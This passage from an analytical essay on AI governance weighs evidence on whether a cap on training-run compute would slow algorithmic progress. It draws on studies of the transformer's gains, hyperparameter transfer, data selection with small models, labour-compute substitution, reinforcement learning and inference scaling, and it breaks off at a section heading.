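The trend may be partly an illusion, though. Barnett measured how much compute researchers used, which can be much more than they needed, and found that those with more chips used more FLOP. The eight entries from 2024 are also an unusual group, because DeepSeek produced five of them, and one of those five only retests a method from 2022. Barnett expects researchers short of compute to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and turn to ideas that suit small models.

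DeepSeek had good reason to save compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that its chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The paper also points out that DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 31 million for a Llama model that was no better. Yet on four of its five entries in the catalogue, DeepSeek used between 40 and 90 times the training compute of GPT-2, so it evidently still thought experiments of that size were worth running.

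### How much of the gain came from the cheap half?

Barnett's count gives the transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment to it, although innovations differ enormously in value. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies frequently find compute-equivalent gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and once in a while 10x. It takes nearly 13 gains of 1.2x to multiply to 10x. If most of the large gains needed more compute than the cap allowed, a cap that left half the innovations possible could still have prevented most of the progress.

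The best available breakdown points the other way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reconstructs a total gain of about 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, for models trained at the scale typical of 2023. Replacing the older LSTM architecture with the transformer contributed 352x. Changing to the Chinchilla balance of model size and data contributed 3.7x, and everything else together 2.6x. Because these factors multiply, logarithms give each one's share:

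- transformer: log(352)/log(3,360), or about 72%
- Chinchilla: about 16%
- everything else: about 12%

Developing the transformer took 50 times less compute than Barnett's line, while the Chinchilla laws took about 50 times more. The remaining 12% of the gain comes from both sides of the line. The half of the catalogue that required less compute therefore supplied at least 72% of the gain, if the reconstruction is roughly right.

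It may not be, because the researchers trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated from there, so a small error in the slope changes the total a great deal. Another version of the study's abstract, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, gives 6,930x. The 352x for the transformer is also an estimate for a scale at which the transformer's inventors never trained. Sanderson and colleagues directly compared the original transformers with the translation systems they matched or beat in 2017. A small transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, while the best earlier system had used 7.7 × 10^19. For a larger pair, the figures were 2.3 × 10^19 and 1.2 × 10^21. The gain was therefore 20x to 50x, and it was already visible in the original paper's small experiments. For mixture of experts, the family of methods to which DeepSeekMoE belongs, Sanderson and colleagues estimate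 a gain of about 7x.

These totals are a shaky basis for prediction because one invention, the transformer, accounts for most of them. It happened to come from work on eight chips in one machine, and nobody can tell from a single case whether the next gain of that size will take as little computing power to find. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts all the improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer, at "maybe 10×".

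The catalogue also covers little about data, which may have mattered more than any of this since 2019. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a typical training method and a typical public collection of text from each of several years and trained models on the different combinations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP per model, changing from the 2019 text to the 2025 text had the same effect as 12x the compute, and changing the method had the same effect as 3.7x. Only four of Barnett's entries concern data. Two are ways to split text into tokens, and the two that improve the text itself, de-duplication and a final stage of training on high-quality data, are above the GPT-2 line.

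Patel and Han could tell good text from bad with runs a two-hundredth the size of GPT-2. Their essay cites a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements in data look like something automated researchers could find simply by testing. A cap on training runs would still allow that kind of work. Patel and Han suspect that careful text selection matters less for large models, which can absorb poor text along with the good. If so, the small runs overstate the benefit for frontier models, but a developer limited to modest-sized models would still benefit.

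### Failed attempts

Published papers describe the experiments that worked. Barnett's figures leave out failed attempts, the earlier research that each paper built on, and much of the later full-scale testing. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed the Chinchilla laws by training Chinchilla itself, but the estimate of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP for those laws can't include that run, which took more than five times as much compute.

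Nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded each success, but the catalogue allows a rough test. If every innovation had actually taken ten times the published compute, the number within GPT-2's compute would fall from 21 to 15. At a hundred times, it would fall to 12, including the nine that needed negligible FLOP. A cap on a researcher's total compute could therefore have prevented much more progress than Barnett's headline result suggests. The correction matters much less for a cap on individual training runs, because fifty failed attempts multiply the total compute by about fifty without making any single run larger.

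### Did cheap compute cause the ideas?

A more fundamental objection comes from a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI safety write. Commenting on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post about image-recognition models, this person argued that permanently stopping training runs beyond the current size would at most roughly double the time to advanced AI. The commenter said that researchers do use a lot of compute to improve their methods, but spread it across many small runs.

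Another participant answered that such comparisons of old and new methods are useful for forecasting but cannot be used to predict what would happen if compute stopped growing, because "compute causes algorithmic progress". Researchers make breakthroughs through a great deal of trial and error, which takes compute. Without that compute, good ideas go unused because nobody can tell them from bad ones. The commenter gave the example of ResNets, a very successful design for image recognition. Its central idea had supposedly existed since 1989 without anyone being able to use it.

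A commenter on johnswentworth's post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* (2023) made the same argument. The commenter asked readers to imagine that chips had stopped improving in 2011, and thought it absurd that researchers would have made all the later discoveries on those chips, only at half the speed. The commenter added that if small experiments were enough, deep learning would have taken off long before graduate students could afford the hardware.

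Applied to Barnett's catalogue, the objection is that a discovery may seem to have needed little compute only because compute was plentiful at the time. Eight P100s were a modest machine in 2017 but would have been an extraordinary one twenty years earlier. A researcher with cheap chips can try odd ideas on a whim, even if most of them fail. The history shows how much compute the successful experiments used, but it can't show that the same people would have thought of them, or chosen to run them, if compute had been scarce.

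This objection seems right, and it seriously undermines attempts to infer from old papers what a general shortage of chips would do. For example, it considerably weakens Barnett's inference that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

The argument that abundant compute led to these ideas has less force against a cap on training runs. The first participant replied that the proposal was to stop large runs, while compute in general would keep getting cheaper. Researchers would still have abundant compute, and they might even have more if companies gave them what they saved on large runs. Only a limit on total research compute would remove that abundance.

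The first participant maintained that people who look for better transformers run small experiments and extrapolate, so they know quite well how the big run will turn out before they start it. A third participant wanted more systematic evidence, saying that some techniques reportedly work much better above a certain size, and that even experiments that are modest by frontier standards take a tremendous amount of compute because the frontier has moved so fast. Both points count against a very low cap, which would forbid some of those experiments. Under a higher cap, they matter mainly to someone who hopes to use a method beyond the cap, because developers who obey it need methods that work at the permitted size and can test them directly.

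### What a better study would measure

Epoch AI lists the strength of compute bottlenecks among the field's big open problems and expects progress on it to be hard, but some of the gaps in Barnett's study are practical. The most useful number for a training-run cap is the size of the largest single run that researchers needed before they could trust an innovation, and the catalogue's totals don't show it. AI companies' records would show it, along with the failed attempts. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers as a substitute for those records, and would extend the catalogue to post-training, which it leaves out.

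A better study would also pair the compute used to develop each improvement with the gain it produced, measured at several model sizes, so that the transformer doesn't count the same as a faster way to split text. Barnett proposes this too. Multiplying the separate gains can overstate the total, because improvements overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which a set of changes gave a 7.9x gain when combined, although their separate gains multiply to 21.7x.

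None of this would answer the counterfactual objection, which needs an experiment. Researchers could give several teams the methods of some past year and a long list of ideas, good and bad, people were considering at the time. Each team would get the same total compute but a different limit on the size of a single run, and would have to choose which ideas to adopt. The researchers would then train models of the largest permitted size with each team's choices to see how much progress the limit had prevented. A second set of teams, with the same limit on each run but different total compute budgets, would show how much of the progress had depended on cheap compute.

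## What do very large experiments show that medium ones do not?

A cap on the size of training runs still allows any experiment below the cap, so its effect on research depends on how well smaller runs predict the results of larger ones. Here, a medium-scale experiment is a training run that uses roughly 0.1% to 10% of the compute of the largest current runs. If the largest runs took 10^27 FLOP, medium-scale experiments would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

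Some people think medium-sized experiments teach researchers nearly everything they need. In their view, researchers can choose the settings, data and architecture on smaller models, extrapolate, and find few surprises in the large run. A cap would then stop companies from building the largest models but would hardly slow them in learning how to. Others think researchers can learn the decisive facts only near the frontier, because some methods stop working at larger scale, others only start to help there, and some abilities appear only in large enough models. In that case a cap would also limit what researchers learn.

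### When the worse recipe overtakes the better one

Suppose a researcher has two recipes for training a model. Let C be the compute used in a run, as a multiple of the compute used in a small test run. Recipe A reaches a loss of C^-0.05 and recipe B reaches a loss of 1.05 × C^-0.06, counting only the part of the loss that training can reduce.

| C | Loss with A | Loss with B | B compared with A |
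|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 5.0% worse |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.915 | 2.6% worse |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.3% worse |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.694 | 2.0% better |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 4.2% better |

The curves cross where C^0.01 = 1.05, at C = 1.05^100, or about 130. These small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. At C = 1, recipe A needs only 38% as much compute as recipe B to reach B's loss, but at C = 10,000 it needs 2.4 times as much.

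A researcher who compares the recipes at only one size, anywhere up to 100, will reject B, but with runs at 1, 10 and 100 they will see the gap closing and can project where the curves cross. The projection requires precise measurements, because if the measured gaps at 1 and 100 are each off by one percentage point, in opposite directions, the projected crossing moves from 130 to about 60 or about 900.

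If a cap allows runs only up to C = 100, B is worse at every permitted size, so a developer who obeys the cap loses nothing by rejecting B. The point where B becomes better matters only to someone preparing for larger runs, either in secret or after the cap ends.

Small training runs also gave researchers the wrong scaling law at first. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan tested, but that their efficiency diverges in larger runs. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to the small size of the models, to parameters left out of the count and to a fixed-length warm-up period. But Hoffmann's runs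 were also far below the frontier, mostly smaller than GPT-2's, so better-designed experiments of modest size were enough to find the mistake.

### Choosing settings on small models

Before training, developers choose settings called hyperparameters. The most important is the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Developers can typically train a frontier model only once at full size, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out, so they have to find good settings on smaller models.

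Copying training settings from a small model to a large one used to be unreliable. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports a test in which the best learning rate for a simple network changed about tenfold as its width, the number of values each layer passes on, grew from 256 to 8,192. The large network did very badly with the small one's best rate. The paper's remedy, muTransfer, adjusts each layer's starting values and learning rate to the width, so that a training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount in narrow and wide models.

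The paper explains the idea with a sum of n random numbers, multiplied by a constant c to bring it to a useful size. The best c depends on n. But with c = α/√n, the best α is nearly the same for every large n, so researchers can find it with little compute using a small n and reuse it for a large one.

The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the training. Their mathematical justification covered only transfer between models of different widths. They had only experimental evidence for transfer to deeper models and longer training, and settings meant to prevent overfitting did not transfer.

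Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, extended the method at Apple. They tuned a model with 50 million parameters and used its settings unchanged in a run with about 600 times as much compute. They also tried tuning each type of component separately. At the small scale, a model with ordinary tuning had to train 2.3 times as long to do equally well. In the large run the advantage was only 1.32x, so the small experiment showed which method was better but greatly overstated its benefit.

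Other researchers have found limits to the method. The best learning rate falls as training gets longer, and *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* gives a correction for this. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports research in which muTransfer helped mainly early in training unless developers also adjusted weight decay, a setting that gradually shrinks the parameters. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a study of image models, the settings also worked for wider models, but a much deeper model learned poorly with them.

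Researchers could notice these limits only by training a longer or deeper model than the one they had tuned. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) states the general rule that small models alone cannot establish that small models predict large ones, so someone has to check with larger runs. It also cites developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Medium-scale experiments, as defined here, have to predict the results of runs with at most a thousand times their compute. Under a cap, developers could check their predictions only up to the cap.

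### Choosing data on small models

Choosing training data is a harder test, because the researcher has to decide which of many collections of text will make the best large model. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often results from small models lead to the right choice. The team, mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 collections of text, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random starting points.

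For every pair of training data collections, the researchers checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model with 1 billion parameters, judging by ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better collection for about 80% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each small model took about 2% as much compute as a large one. Some of the wrong predictions probably involved collections that are almost equally good, because scores for the same collection varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points.

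Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to models of several sizes. None of them beat the simple ranking at one size for the same compute, although in theory they should, because a ranking at one size can't predict a crossing. The curves often crossed, but the researchers found it difficult to distinguish true crossings from noise, the same problem that measurement errors cause in the example above.

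Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found a reason researchers choose the wrong training data that has little to do with the size of the experiment. They trained models with 125 million parameters on a well-known collection of web text and on a version with more of the repeated text removed. The original gave better results at one common learning rate, but the version with less repetition did better at a slightly higher one. Researchers usually compare collections using identical settings, while the engineers who train the final model adjust the settings to the data, so researchers can choose the wrong collection.

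Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate at least thirty times lower than usual. With such small steps, a collection of training data does well if it moves the model in the right direction. With larger steps, the curvature of the loss also matters and can change the ranking of collections, even reversing it. After the learning rate was lowered, the small models' ranking of 23 collections was close to that of carefully tuned models with 1 billion parameters (the rank correlation was above 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

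These studies use suitable ratios of small to large models, but even the large models are far below frontier size. DataDecide's largest models took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP each, less than GPT-2. Nobody has published a similar test of whether researchers can use runs of 10^24 FLOP to pick the right data for runs of 10^26. Wang and colleagues report that data teams at frontier companies routinely rely on small models, so the companies evidently find them useful, though perhaps only because testing data on large models is expensive.

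### Surprises in large runs

Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". This supports the claim that frontier experiments are necessary, at least for building frontier models.

Large runs can also break down. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* lists problems that arise as models, clusters and training times grow: gradients (the signals used to adjust each parameter) explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes impossibly slow. The essay suggests that better model designs since 2019 have helped mainly by making large amounts of compute usable, a benefit its own small comparisons could not measure. Some breakdowns also occur in small runs. The essay's version of GPT-3 had sudden gradient spikes, although none of the essay's runs used more than 10^19 FLOP.

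A company that obeys a cap doesn't need to prevent breakdowns in training runs above it. If the cap ended, the company would have to find and fix them before it could make full use of a much larger run. This should slow its catch-up somewhat, even if the chips were ready.

The most contested surprises are abilities that seem to appear suddenly, like GPT-3's arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps can come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If its success rate at each step rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole problem rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Someone who counts only complete solutions will see almost no success at first and then a leap, although the model's skill at each step improved steadily and a researcher could have measured it in smaller models.

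*DataDecide* offers a partial test of this explanation. Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability that small models gave to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers. On two programming benchmarks, this raised how often the small models' results identified the better data from near chance to 80%, so counting correct answers seems to have hidden a usable signal. On two mathematics benchmarks, the change did not help unless the researchers judged the large models by probabilities too.

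Predicting how well a large model will do on a test is harder still. A common method predicts the loss from the compute, then converts the loss to a test score with an S-shaped curve. If all the small models score near chance, they lie on the flat bottom of the curve and give little indication of where it starts to rise. Even if every sudden jump in scores is an artefact of scoring, it may remain hard to predict when a model will be able to solve the whole problem, which is often the date that matters.

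Some training methods also depend on abilities that small models lack. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback and training models to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. Researchers could have thought of both methods early, but they needed more capable models to see them work. A very low cap set in 2019 might have prevented both discoveries. A cap near today's frontier could prevent the discovery only of methods that need a more capable model than anyone can train under it, and there would be fewer of these over time as efficiency gains made more capable models possible under the same cap.

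### Methods that benefit from scale

Sanderson and colleagues divide improvements into compute-independent methods, which help about equally in small and large runs, and compute-dependent methods, which do little or even cause harm in small runs but help in large ones. They classify a method by the size of run at which it shows its main benefit, which may be far larger than the size at which it was invented.

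To test the distinction, the researchers trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of full training for such a model. They measured how many steps each version needed to reach the loss of an unimproved model. A gain of 2x means it needed half as many steps, and a gain below 1x means the method wasted compute.

| Method | Type | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
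|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position embedding | independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| These three together | independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |

Layer normalisation keeps a model's internal values within a steady range. The last two methods save memory or computation in attention, the step where a transformer relates each token to the others. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that progress would continue even if compute stopped growing, because the compute-independent methods gave gains of up to 3.5x in tiny models. They also conclude that the most valuable methods, such as the transformer, depend on compute.

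The experiment supports this only weakly. The combined gain from the supposedly independent methods fell by almost half when the model merely doubled in size, and the dependent methods never produced a gain above 1x. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. At 110 million parameters, both dependent methods finished with a lower loss than the unimproved model, which should give a gain of at least 1x by the paper's definition. The larger model also has less than a three-thousandth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, so these results provide very little evidence about frontier models.

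Henry Josephson, a co-author, made a stronger case for large experiments in a guest essay for Epoch AI. He attributed perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain from better methods to compute-dependent ones and argued that companies with a lot of compute have an advantage in finding them. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, had objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed although there are fewer frontier-scale runs worldwide. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. He thought experiments of this size probably give enough information to identify promising compute-dependent methods without constant frontier runs.

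In his reply, he concedes most of what matters for a cap. A hundred H100s running at their rated speed perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a month, which is one fortieth of a 10^25 cap. If experiments of that size are enough to recognise the important methods, a 10^25 cap leaves researchers plenty of room to look for them, whereas a 10^23 cap would prohibit experiments of that size.

### How much past progress depended on larger runs

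*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures more directly how a method's advantage changes with compute. The older LSTM architecture needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extending the curves, the researchers estimated that the transformer's advantage was about 77x at the compute typical of 2017 and 352x at that of 2023. By contrast, removing four later improvements from the transformer made it worse by a nearly constant factor at every size.

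The gain from Hoffmann's correction to Kaplan also grows with scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the paper's total gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had earlier attributed only about a fifth of the progress they measured to the transformer, but they acknowledged that this estimate could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute effectively.

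Some apparent progress may therefore need no new ideas. The paper gives the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer.

The paper's reconstruction allows a rough estimate of how much progress a cap would have prevented. If a cap had held training runs at the 2017 level until 2023, and researchers had still found all the same methods, the transformer's advantage would have stayed at 77x, and Hoffmann's correction would have made little difference at that size. The total gain would have been roughly 80x to 200x instead of 3,360x, depending on how many of the smaller improvements the 77x already includes. This is a large loss, but more than half of the gain would remain on a logarithmic scale.

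The assumption that researchers would have found the same methods may be wrong. Sanderson and colleagues warn that a method that benefits from scale may look modest in small runs, so limits on compute could keep people from discovering it. In their own experiments, though, the transformer was already well ahead of the LSTM in tiny runs, so a small comparison would have picked the right architecture but greatly underestimated it. They also cite an earlier study in which LSTMs were more efficient at small sizes, so whether small runs reveal the better architecture may depend on the task.

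All this depends on extrapolating from very small runs. Epoch AI objects that the degree of scale-dependence might change with scale. It also thinks the past year's gains, which took little extra training compute, are easier to explain by better data than by applying old methods to larger runs.

### Can more researchers replace large experiments?

A researcher who is short of compute can choose experiments more carefully, or design a smaller one that answers the same question. How far research labour can replace compute in this way is becoming more important as AI systems take over research work, because companies may soon be able to add research labour much faster than they can build data centres.

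Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to get the same research done at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. Compute and staff are substitutes if σ is above 1, so enough extra staff can make up for scarce compute, but they are complements if σ is below 1, and extra staff then achieve less and less until the company gets more compute.

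Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for total research effort F:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight of compute. Suppose γ is one half, K and L both start at 1, and a company increases its labour tenfold without adding compute. If σ is 2.58, research effort rises to 4.6 times its starting level. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 1.8 times, and no amount of labour can raise it beyond 2 times. If σ is zero, it doesn't rise.

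Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from staff numbers, salaries, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. The first version of their model, which assumes only that researchers need compute, gives an estimate of 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes.

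In the second version, researchers need experiments close to the size of the frontier, so K is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. Training runs grew so fast that one such experiment became more expensive relative to a salary, yet the companies still shifted their spending towards compute, which suggests that labour could not replace the experiments. The estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so in this version adding researchers achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

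The data, 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, give little basis for choosing between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The two results mostly show how much the estimate depends on whether experiments must grow with the frontier.

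Newer economic models have not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats labour, experimental compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu on the danger of running short of experiments but leaves that bottleneck out of its own model.

Whitfill and Wu's second version also accounts for extrapolation. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier training run, the same compute allows a thousand times as many experiments. If that factor stays constant, it doesn't change the estimate of σ, but better extrapolation tools, such as muTransfer, would raise the factor and ease the compute shortage.

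Even if the second version is right, a cap on training runs would not necessarily leave researchers short of experiments, because it limits the size of each run while research compute can keep growing. A limit on research compute would be stricter. If experiments near the frontier are essential, neither more researchers nor AI systems doing their work could make up for the missing compute. If labour is a good substitute for compute, they could make up for much of it, and the limit would weaken as AI took over more of the research.

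## Can models keep improving without larger pretraining runs?

Most of the evidence on better methods so far comes from pretraining. Developers can also make a model more capable after pretraining, or get better answers from it by using more compute each time they run it. If those gains are large enough, AI could advance for years even if everyone complied with a cap.

OpenAI's history is the closest thing to a test of this question. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, as part of Pachocki's proposal for limits on loss. The loss hardly changed for almost three years, although the models became much more capable, and then it fell steeply in 2026.

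### Almost three years of nearly flat loss

OpenAI measured its models on a held-out sample of its own code and reported log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. To calculate it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token in the sample, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.99, or 37%, per token.

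| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The values are well below the 1.69 in Hoffmann's formula because code is more predictable than ordinary web text.

On OpenAI's chart, the loss of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is close to that of GPT-4, from March 2023. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend line that supports this reading in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI-testing organisation METR. The line falls by only 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, or about 0.06 between the two releases, which is less than the drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The exception is GPT-4.5, a much larger model from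 early 2025, whose loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5 in 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that only OpenAI's trend sped up in 2024. Anthropic's sped up in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects the same cause.

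Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures. GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the reasoning model o3, but scores 137 against o3's 149. If GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o came mainly from its larger pretraining run, that run added about 10 points, while reasoning added about 15 with hardly any change in loss.

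OpenAI had practical reasons to rely less on pretraining in this period. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Continuing the earlier growth in pretraining compute would have required about 10^27 FLOP, and might have occupied half of OpenAI's 500,000 or so chips for three months. Researchers had also found ways to get more performance from the same compute. The chip shortage worked somewhat like a cap on pretraining, but OpenAI's models kept improving.

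Toby Ord, a philosopher who also studies AI scaling, worries that the shape of the loss curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI has acknowledged that its held-out sample is small. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the curve. Starting with GPT-4o, OpenAI used a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, so each token covers slightly more text and is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer split the sample into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the flat stretch could hide some real improvement in pretraining. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 avoids the tokenizer problem because both models use the newer one.

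### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming, because a program can check a numerical answer or run the code.

Training a model on its own attempts at problems can take as much compute as pretraining. The 70-billion-parameter model in the first section took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain. If it makes 100 attempts at each of a million problems, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, it writes a trillion tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. The total is about 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of it for writing the attempts.

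A cap on pretraining would not cover any of this, but a cap on total training compute would, provided the law defines training to include writing the attempts. Otherwise a developer could classify that quarter as inference.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe how a developer could stay below a reporting threshold if each round of training is counted separately. Training a better model from scratch would cross the threshold, so the developer takes an existing model just below it and gives that model a second round of training that is also below it. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found a measurable gain of about 2% at 14.4%. They wrote that fine-tuning usually does little for general ability, a common view at the time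 that is hard to reconcile with the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A cap with a similar allowance for fine-tuning might let developers add reinforcement learning in instalments, each slightly below the limit. Applying the cap to all compute ever used to train the model would prevent this, and the European Union's AI Act already uses cumulative training compute for its threshold. Developers could still shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but only within the cap.

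A cap that leaves out reinforcement learning could also make AI less safe. 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan worries a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings for training its models, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

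### More compute for each answer

Users can improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and choosing the best. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100) and about 99% in 500. Without a reliable check, extra attempts help much less, because someone still has to pick out the correct answer.

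Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training compute this can replace, compared with a model that uses an efficient amount of inference:

| Tasks | Increase in inference compute | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| In general | 100x to 1,000x | about 100x |
| Mathematics and programming | 100,000x to 1,000,000x | 1,000x to 10,000x |

A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 if it used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for each answer. These estimates are rough because Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes. They also say that extra compute per answer can replace training compute only within certain limits. The largest savings in training compute apply to tasks where a computer can often check the result, so they are a poor guide to tasks such as planning a laboratory experiment.

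Extra inference is a better substitute for training in research, or in a single dangerous project, than in a mass-market product, because its cost grows with the number of answers needed. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens, which takes one H100 chip a fifth of a second at its rated speed. Using 1,000 times as much compute would take the chip a little over three minutes, and using a million times as much would take 2.3 days. A research team with one important problem could easily pay for either. But a company that answers 100 million such questions a day would need about 230,000 chips instead of 230 to give every user the thousandfold increase.

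A cap on training compute would not count inference. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most planned laws on advanced AI assumed that models would become more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators take inference into account when they calculate a model's compute. Using the first row of the table, a regulator could treat a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and sold with 1,000 times the usual inference as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP.

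That rule could cover what a developer sells, but if the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone with enough chips can run it for longer. To cover those users too, governments would have to limit the compute anyone may use on one task, which is a much wider restriction than a ban on large training runs. A cap on training runs might even increase inference, because companies could run models on the chips they no longer need for large training runs.

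### Small models trained by large ones

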